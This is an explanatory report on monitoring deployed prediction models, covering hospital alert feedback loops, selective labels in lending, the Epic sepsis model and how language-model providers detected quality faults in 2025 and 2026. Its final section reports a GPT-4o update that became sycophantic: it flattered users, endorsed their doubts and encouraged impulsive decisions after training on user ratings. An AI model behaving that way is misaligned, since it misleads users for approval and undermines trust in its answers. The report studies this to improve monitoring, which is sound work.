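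Using even fewer labels requires stronger assumptions. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) presents a method that can estimate a classifier's performance from the labels of as few as ten randomly chosen cases. It fits a statistical model to the classifier's scores on all cases, labelled or not, and uses the few labels to work out which scores belong to which class. Ten labels alone contain very little information, since at an error rate of 8% there is a 43% chance that they include no errors. Nearly all the precision therefore comes from assumptions about how the scores are distributed, and those assumptions could become false when conditions change.

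An audit can't label an event before it happens. An expert can judge whether a loan application looks sound or a stock looks cheap, but that judgement is a second prediction. If the expert relies on the same outdated pattern as the model, the two will agree and both be wrong.

Experts also make mistakes about facts that already exist. Suppose each scan has two possible answers and reviewers misclassify 5% of scans, independently of the model's errors. A model with a true error rate of 8% would then appear to be wrong on 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 12.2% of scans. A hospital that compared this figure with an 8% baseline from confirmed diagnoses would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse. The hospital should compare each audit with earlier audits done in the same way, and reviewers should give their own answer before they see the model's.

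## When do realised outcomes mislead?

Monitoring realised performance relies on recorded outcomes being a fair test of the predictions. For the parcel shop they are, because its forecasts don't affect the carrier's van. In other settings, outcomes can mislead in ways that waiting longer for labels won't correct. In a hospital, doctors act on a model's warnings and may prevent the outcomes it predicted. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a government can change which borrowers count as behind on their payments.

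### Warnings that prevent the harm

Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients will deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors give all 150 the extra treatment, which prevents three quarters of the 60 deteriorations, leaving 15.

| | Without treatment | Recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
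| Deteriorations among the 150 patients with an alert | 60 | 15 |
| Deteriorations among the 850 patients without one | 40 | 40 |
| Precision (share of alerts that prove correct) | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorations with an alert) | 60% | 27% |

The alerts prevented 45 patients from deteriorating, yet the model's recorded precision is only 10%. A model that picked 150 patients at random would have the same precision if doctors ignored it, because 10% of all patients would deteriorate without the alerts.

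Changes in recorded precision over time can mislead too. If doctors come to distrust the model and treat only a third of the patients with alerts, recorded precision rises from 10% to 30%. A monitor would show an improvement, although 30 more patients deteriorate.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect on a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86. They changed the patients' labels as if the model's alerts had led to more treatment. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell as low as 0.24, although the predictions did not change. It fell below 0.5 because most of the remaining deteriorations were in patients the model had missed by giving them low scores.

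Real alerts change what doctors do. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, a system that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Earlier research had found that TREWS led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital.

Feedback can also make a bad prediction look good. If a lender charges a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, the higher payments may cause one. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for such effects: assign predictions at random, act on them, and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the default rates are α₀ and α₁, the number of cases needed in each group is

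N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the critical value of a chi-squared test at the 5% level. To detect a rise in defaults from 10% to 15%, the lender needs about 336 borrowers per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl call this a minimum, and detecting the effect 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many. The formula also assumes that the prediction affects everyone equally. A lender might be able to run such an experiment, but a hospital could hardly assign treatment by coin toss to patients whose risks it can already estimate.

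### Correcting for treatment

The most direct correction is to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients, who receive standard care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter outcomes, describes such hold-out groups as a source of unbiased data. In the example, the hospital would need about 92 held-out patients whose alerts were hidden to estimate the precision of 40% to within ten percentage points. About 28 of them would deteriorate when treatment could have prevented it. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on them in normal care.

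If the hospital has no hold-out group, it can monitor the patients whom doctors chose not to treat. If doctors had left 30 of the 150 patients with alerts untreated, and those 30 were typical, 12 would have deteriorated, which gives the correct precision of 40%. But doctors are more likely to leave patients untreated if they look less ill, and fewer of those patients would deteriorate, so the estimate would be too low.

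Feng and colleagues show that a monitor of untreated patients can still detect a change in the model's calibration if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how the patients would fare without treatment. The second is that doctors may use information the model lacks, but the resulting bias stays constant, so changes in the measured risk are correct even though its level is wrong. In a simulation where doctors changed how they selected patients for treatment at the same time as the patients' risks changed, the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

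Doctors' trust in the model also affects how quickly such a monitor detects a change. In one set of simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the patients' true risks changed mainly in that group, detection took much longer because few of the affected patients remained untreated. When risks changed as much among low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

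Feng and colleagues also applied their monitor, a version of CUSUM, to past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea after an anaesthetic. The monitor gave an alarm in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The alarm was plausible because the hospital had altered its use of anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many people's health. But the researchers had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The monitor gave no alarm for a second version of the model, which was retrained after every ten patients. This version's predicted risks matched the outcomes, but its AUROC had recovered only from 0.59 to 0.63, so it was still poor at distinguishing patients who would have nausea from those who would not.

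Another method gives more weight to patients who received an unlikely treatment. A patient who had a one-in-ten chance of going untreated, and did go untreated, counts ten times. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several corrected monitors with a naive one that ignored treatment. In the simulation, a model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors could respond by arranging a follow-up appointment.

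The naive monitor was erratic across the 12 scenarios. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the whole population changed, but only because precision had already dropped when doctors began to act on the predictions. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. The most sensitive corrected monitor checked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme.

Assigning the appointments partly at random sped up detection only when the outcomes of patients with appointments had changed. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments, because there were fewer of them. Weighting also works worst for the most accurate models, because if doctors trust the model and treat nearly every high-risk patient, the estimate for all high-risk patients depends on the few who were not treated.

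Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much harm the model's alerts prevented and add it back:

precision = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

sensitivity = 1 − P(D | no A) · P(no A) / (P(D) − CE)

D is a recorded deterioration, A is an alert, and CE is the change the model caused in the overall deterioration rate, which is negative if the model prevented harm. In the example, the model prevented 45 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.045. This gives the correct precision, 0.10 + 0.045/0.15 = 40%, and the correct sensitivity, 1 − 0.040/0.100 = 60%.

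The hospital calculates CE by multiplying the treatment's average effect on treated patients by the share of patients treated, then subtracting the same product for the period before it used the model. In the example, treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points for the 15% of patients who receive it, and nobody received it before the hospital used the model. If the hospital believed the effect was only 20 points, it would estimate the model's precision at 30%.

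The corrected figures closely followed the true ones in simulations with a million patients. The method's main weakness in a hospital is that it assumes the treatment effect is known and, usually, constant. If the treatment stopped working, 60 of the 150 patients with alerts would deteriorate. A hospital that still used the old effect would then calculate a precision of 70%, even though the model had not changed.

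A model can also predict what would happen under each treatment, so that the hospital can compare the patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment they received. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends this approach, ideally with training data from randomised trials. Data from ordinary care are suitable only if the model includes everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Ansari and colleagues note that this is rarely true of published prediction models.

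### Applicants and payments without an outcome

Lenders cannot observe whether the applicants they reject would have defaulted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes 390,644 applications to the US online lender LendingClub in 2012. The lender issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. Based on these records alone, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 89%, if all of them would have.

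Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and lends to the 6,000 people with the lowest predicted risk, 5% of whom default. If 30% of the other 4,000 would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 15%, three times the rate the bank observes. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that testing a credit model only on accepted borrowers overestimates its performance, because these are the applicants with the lowest predicted risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found such tests misleading about both accuracy and fairness.

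Because rejected applicants have no outcome labels, realised performance also cannot show that a model has started rejecting good customers. If the economy improves and the rejected applicants' true risk drops from 30% to 4%, the bank will turn away thousands of good customers while its approved loans perform as well as before.

The bank can estimate the default rate among applicants it would otherwise reject by lending to a small random share of them. If it approves 5% of the 4,000, it makes 200 extra loans, each of which represents 20 applicants. If the true default rate is 30%, about 60 of these borrowers default, and the estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the bank loses $5,000 on each default and earns $1,000 on each repaid loan, the experiment costs about $160,000.

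The bank must choose the sample of rejected applicants at random. If loan officers pick the most promising ones, the whole group will look safer than it is. Statisticians call labels "missing at random" if the recorded information fully explains who has one. In that case, the bank can correct the bias by giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, if there are any.

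Weighting can't fully correct the bias if officers also used information that the model doesn't have, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, banks can rarely tell whether officers did this.

Their own data from a lender of small loans included a trial in which the lender approved applicants at random, so they could test corrections on borrowers who represented all applicants. Guessing the missing labels and adding them to the training data improved the model only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was more useful. They estimated the model's performance on all applicants using assumptions about how many rejected applicants would default, and their results suggest that using these estimates to choose acceptance rates would raise profit by about 8%.

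Fraud detection has the same gap, because a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Suppose 10,000 payments include 100 frauds, and the model blocks 90 payments, of which 60 are frauds. The bank later receives complaints about the 40 frauds it let through, but it can't tell from them that 30 of the blocked payments were legitimate. To find out, it could let through a random tenth of the payments the model would block and see which are reported as fraud, but this would allow about six more frauds. Testing only small payments would reduce the losses, but the result would apply only to small payments.

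Doctors have called a version of this problem verification bias since at least 1983. It arises because only patients who look ill enough receive the test that settles the diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that detect blocked heart arteries, cites evidence that scoring a model only on tested patients can substantially misstate how well it works for everyone else.

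### Missed payments that nobody recorded

In 2020 the labels changed meaning. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April, and banks expected a wave of defaults. The consultancy Protiviti (2021) reports that a group of banks increased its allowances for bad loans from $80.5 billion to $108.2 billion in the second quarter. Yet Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021) report in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* that recorded arrears on mortgages and car loans fell.

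Part of the fall in delinquencies came from how loans were reported. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, homeowners with federally backed mortgages could pause their payments for up to a year. Lenders could not report a loan as delinquent during the pause if the borrower had been up to date beforehand. Many lenders offered similar relief on other loans, and credit bureaus listed some borrowers who had already fallen behind as current. When Dettling and Lambie-Hanson added borrowers with payment relief to those in arrears, the combined share closely followed unemployment and was higher in states with more unemployment.

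But many people really could pay. A family of four with an income below $150,000 received $3,400 in April, and the unemployed received an extra $600 a week until the end of July. Most of the unemployed had more income than in their old jobs, whereas benefits typically replace about 40% of lost wages in a recession. In a comparison of counties over time, the combined rate of arrears and relief was about a quarter lower when income support was more generous, though Dettling and Lambie-Hanson caution that this is a correlation.

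A monitor needs to separate these two effects. Suppose a model predicts that 50 of 1,000 borrowers will stop paying, and 50 do, but 40 of them have payment relief and are recorded as current. The records show only ten borrowers who stopped paying, so the model appears to have predicted five times too many. If the lender retrained the model on these records, it would learn to predict that people who lose their jobs keep paying. If government support had instead enabled the 40 to pay, the records would be correct, but they would describe repayment with support and could mislead the lender once that support ended.

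The same false labels also affected the models' inputs. The share of Americans with subprime credit scores fell faster after March 2020, and a Federal Reserve (2021) note attributes this largely to the payment-relief rules. Some applicants would have looked safer to a lender that selected customers by credit score, partly because their missed payments had gone unrecorded.

| Signal in 2020 | What it showed | Whom it misled, or could mislead |
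|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | A record rise | Banks forecasting loan losses, which expected too many |
| Recorded arrears | A fall | Lenders judging whether borrowers could pay |
| Credit scores | Fewer risky borrowers | Lenders choosing new customers |
| Arrears plus payment relief | A rise in line with unemployment | Anyone who counted all relief as future default |

Banks had built unemployment into their models, in effect as an environmental stress indicator. In 2020 it correctly showed that households were in trouble, but its usual link to defaults had broken. *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, August 2020) said that forecasts of a surge in defaults had so far been wrong, and that modellers were learning to include other measures of income. *Credit card loss forecasting* (2024) reports large errors at many banks in 2020.

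As economies recovered in 2021, the models erred in the other direction, producing loss forecasts that banks considered too low, according to Risk.net in *From one extreme to another*. Banks adjusted the figures by hand.

*Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance* argues that the models of 2020 were not simply broken, because their forecasts give an upper bound on losses without government help. That may be right, but no one can check it against outcomes because the government did help. Similarly, a hospital can't observe how the patients it treated would have fared without treatment. The paper proposes a separate, explicit adjustment for each policy. Recording payment relief as a separate outcome would also help with monitoring, because lenders could later see how many borrowers who received it resumed paying.

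### A steady average while the patients changed

Even correct labels can mislead when an operator averages performance over many groups. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, using a model that detected 14 findings, such as pneumonia. In March 2020, COVID-19 patients began to arrive with an unusual pattern of lung damage and many other patients stayed away, but the model's average AUROC across the findings hardly changed.

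A monitor that used no labels did detect the change, after a delay. It condensed each image into 512 numbers, combined these with the model's 14 outputs, and tested whether a recent sample of 500 images differed from an earlier one.

The steady AUROC doesn't show that the model was safe to use on the new patients. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC didn't measure whether the model recognised it. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write them. An average over 14 findings also hides a serious problem with any one finding. If the AUROC for one finding fell from 0.85 to 0.71, the average would drop by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients between hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings varied more.

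This is the strongest case for monitoring inputs as well as outcomes. Outcomes cover only what the labels were designed to record, whereas an input monitor can react to patients for whom no label exists yet.

It can also reveal that an audit is out of date. In an example similar to one from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 25% of women, the audit shows an error rate of 9.7%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 23.3%, but the audit still shows 9.7% until the hospital changes its sample.

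The study doesn't show that the alarm prevented any harm, since the model's measured performance stayed steady. It also tested successive periods without correcting for the number of tests, which makes false alarms more likely.

The monitor's sensitivity also varied widely. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase in patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up an extra 5% of the sample, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when they made up an extra 30%. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients, even when they made up an extra 50% of the sample. A small clinic might need months to collect enough images.

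Later research has focused on what an alarm means. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* reports that another group used medical images together with model outputs to help identify real shifts in the images. It also raises the question of what a hospital should do when one monitored signal changes and another doesn't, and cites guidance that every monitor should have a planned response. For the X-ray model, a sensible response would have been for radiologists to check a sample of the new patients' images, including for findings outside the original 14.

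### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the medical-record software company Epic released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction models performed worse in real hospitals than Epic had reported.

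In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them involving sepsis, in four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The table shows the range across the four systems, with each alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

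| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The improvement is large, but at least 74% of the patients the new version flagged did not develop sepsis. A hospital could truthfully report results that count each visit once, as these figures do, or results that count every prediction. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and when Wong and colleagues evaluated each prediction separately, only 2–4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

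The results also leave out some of the hardest cases. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

The labels depended on what doctors did. A patient counted as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could therefore help produce the label it predicted by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. It could also lead to early treatment that prevented organ failure, making a correct alert look like a false alarm. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having it.

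Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. But the alerts could still have changed which patients were recorded as having sepsis without changing the overall rate. Because only version 2 was prompting doctors, this could also have distorted the comparison between the versions. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

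They also scored the model using only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders is a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. The AUROC of version 2 fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, so most of its apparent skill did not depend on doctors' existing suspicions.

The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

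## How do providers notice that a language model has got worse?

The sepsis study had a label for every hospital visit, but companies that run language models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), have none for most of their models' answers. No later event proves a summary or a piece of advice right or wrong. Users may notice a mistake, but many will leave without mentioning it.

Quality also has many dimensions, such as accuracy, speed, brevity and friendliness, and an update that improves one can harm another.

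The provider does, though, have one advantage over a fund or a hospital. When a language model gets worse, the provider has often caused the decline itself by changing the model, its instructions, or the software and chips that run it. It can put the same questions to the model before and after a change, and if it already knows the right answers, the maturation lag is zero. It can also undo the change. Even so, the faults in the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 lasted between four days and five weeks.

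### From server load to completed tasks

Server load is a language model provider's closest equivalent to the VIX. Providers also track latency (how long an answer takes) and the error rate (the share of requests that fail). None of these signals detects a silent failure, but they work well for outages. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted logins and other functions, and OpenAI (2026) reports elevated errors during two periods of 51 and 34 minutes.

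| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Load, latency, error rate | Outages and overload | Bad answers delivered on time |
| Record of which model answered | Requests sent to the wrong model | Faults in the right model |
| Token probabilities on a fixed prompt | Very small changes to the model | Whether the change did harm |
| Repeated test set | Lower scores on its tasks | Anything the tests leave out |
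| Task success | Whether the model did the job | Work with no checkable result |
| User corrections | Mistakes that users noticed | Mistakes they overlooked |
| Ratings and complaints | Problems nobody had tested for | Bad answers that users like |

Task success comes closest to realised performance. It is easiest to measure for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In Anthropic's example, an agent may tell the user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

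Checking a record of which model answered takes much less work. In August 2026, users on OpenAI's forum examined the data that ChatGPT's servers sent with each answer. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one of them reports choosing a GPT-5.6 reasoning model on 23 August and receiving answers from the smaller GPT-5.5-mini, with no notice of the switch. That user saw normal routing return on 26 August, but another still had the problem on a new account.

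### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The table is based on Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small models.

| Fault | Requests affected | Began | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | 4 September |
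| Corrupted output | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | Some to Haiku 3.5, probably also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouting sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across servers sent many more requests there, and the share of requests misrouted peaked two days later. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers for a whole conversation while others saw nothing unusual.

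The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault affected how Claude picks its next token. The model gives every token a probability, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate routine to find the most probable ones. A compiler bug sometimes made the routine drop the best token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

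Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. According to its status record, *Model output quality* (2025), it opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the misrouting began. On 9 September it said that two of the problems were resolved and that user reports had helped to isolate them. Three days later it found that the token-selection fault had also affected Opus 3.

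Anthropic says heavy demand caused none of this, so a monitor of server load would not have detected it. Anthropic's test sets also missed the problem, which it attributes partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. Suppose a task takes an agent 50 steps, 1% of steps contain a corrupted token, and the agent recovers from 95% of these errors. Users would see something odd in about 39% of tasks, but only about 2.5% would fail because of it. Scores on a test that checks only the final result would barely change, even though many users would have good reason to complain.

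Privacy rules slowed the investigation as well, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

### How many test tasks does it take?

Suppose a model normally completes a share p₀ of its test tasks, and a change lowers this to p₁. The provider runs n tasks before the change and n after it. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs

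n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

This requires more tasks than the audit of hospital scans described earlier, because the provider has to measure the baseline too. If many earlier runs have established the baseline, about half as many tasks are enough.

| Fall in the success rate | Tasks in each run | Tasks if the baseline is known |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | About 300 | 150 |
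| 60% to 55% | About 1,200 | 600 |
| 60% to 57% | About 3,300 | 1,660 |
| 60% to 59% | About 30,000 | 15,000 |

A provider can use fewer tasks if it gives the model the same ones in both runs. For example, if a model solves half of the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, its average is 60%, but the variance between runs is only about half what the formula assumes. The provider then needs about half as many tasks, although the result applies only to those tasks. A provider that repeats the comparison every day also needs one of the always-valid tests described earlier.

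The formula also shows how hard the misrouting was to detect from an average. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose their success rate fell from 60% to 40%.

- When 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting this takes nearly 1.2 million tasks per run.
- At 16%, the overall rate falls by 3.2 points, which takes about 2,900.
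- If the provider tests each group of servers separately, it sees the full 20-point gap, and about 75 tasks per group are enough.

Separating test results by server helps far more than enlarging the test set. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. These tests will include misrouted requests in their natural proportion, so they could still miss a small fault unless Anthropic also separates the results by server. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters before each release and replaced the approximate token-selection routine with an exact one.

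Engineers can detect some faults without judging the quality of a model's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software against a known result. One bug involved an approximate routine, whose output engineers could have compared with that of an exact one. But the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and a unit test would have had to reproduce those.

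### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented quality incident of 2026 also happened at Anthropic. Users' complaints varied widely with the dates and features involved, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Purpose | In use | Effect |
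|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March – 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's inactivity | Faster, cheaper restarts | 26 March – 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep messages short | Fewer words | 16–20 April | Code quality fell |

All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, so a provider that watched only latency and cost might have thought the product was improving. The deletion bug was a partial exception. It made Claude Code delete old reasoning at every turn instead of once, which also stopped it from reusing stored prompts. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An unusual rise in token use could have been an early clue, though it would not have proved that the answers were worse.

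Anthropic chose to lower the reasoning effort after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision. The tests had detected the loss of quality but couldn't measure how much it mattered to users.

The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts every task in a new session could not have triggered it. An unrelated display change also hid the bug in most sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

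Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction to keep messages short. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One low score among many evaluations could be chance, but a similar drop for two models makes that less likely. If the figure means three percentage points, then by the formula, detecting the drop reliably could take thousands of tasks.

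The more sensitive tests that Anthropic had promised in 2025 didn't prevent this. One likely reason is that the earlier faults were in the systems that run the model, whereas the new ones were in the product built around it. Customers who used the same models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run broad tests on every change to the model's instructions, and to release risky changes gradually. It says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

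OpenAI had a shorter and less well-documented incident in May. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that the head of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, acknowledged two bugs that had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for about 48 hours.

### Monitoring from outside

Customers can also rerun tests themselves. After reading Anthropic's 2025 account, the independent project MarginLab began testing Claude Code every day. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's aim, which is to find statistically significant drops in performance. MarginLab uses programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. It runs them in the latest public version of Claude Code, so the tests can detect faults in the product as well as in the model.

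MarginLab runs 50 tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change counts as significant if it exceeds 13.8 percentage points over a day, 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks), or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). A true fall has to be about 1.4 times the threshold for MarginLab to detect it 80% of the time, or roughly 20, 7 and 3.3 points respectively.

The harmful length instruction was in use for four days, long enough for a tracker of this size to run about 200 tasks. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tracker would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting a three-point drop, even if its baseline were known perfectly.

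New models also change the baseline. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown found that the pass rate rose from about 54% to 65% after a model upgrade, then fell to about 52%. A score of 54% was normal before the upgrade but about 11 points below normal just after it, so a tracker needs a new baseline for each model.

Cost is another obstacle. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method doesn't test quality at all. It sends the single letter "x" to a model and requests one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method averages them over many requests in each of two periods and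 calculates

S = (1/k) × Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and k is the number of tokens. To find out whether S is unusually large, the method shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often chance alone produces a value at least as high.

Checking a model every hour for a year this way would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. On models that Chauvin and colleagues had deliberately altered, usually only slightly, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.878 for the algebra questions. They also monitored 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those the researchers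 contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

Like an input monitor, this method reacts to harmless changes, such as an improvement or new hardware. It could also miss real harm. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of 24 hourly checks goes there is only about 18%. The method would also have missed the Claude Code faults, which left the API unchanged.

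Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's answers. The method looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the reply, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of this kind. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap checks to decide when to investigate more thoroughly.

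### When users like a worse model

A larger test helps only if it measures the right thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard tests generally looked fine before the release. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who had liked it.

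Approval can rise as answers get worse. Suppose a fifth of users' messages contain a false belief or a bad plan. Users approve of 40% of the old model's answers to these messages, which challenge the mistake, and 90% of the new model's, which agree with it. Both models get 70% approval on all other messages. Overall approval rises from 64% to 74%, although the new model answers a fifth of messages badly. A larger A/B test would only make the provider more confident that the update was an improvement.

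The A/B test was also not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that OpenAI had added to the rewards used in training this version. A model trained on such ratings can be expected to score well on them.

In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A user can rate advice within seconds but may need months to find out whether it was good.

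OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o to all its users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Unlike Anthropic's misrouting, this fault affected the version that all GPT-4o users received, so unaffected traffic didn't dilute its effects. User feedback had hidden the problem before the release but helped to reveal it afterwards, since written complaints can describe a flaw in a way that a count of thumbs-up ratings cannot.

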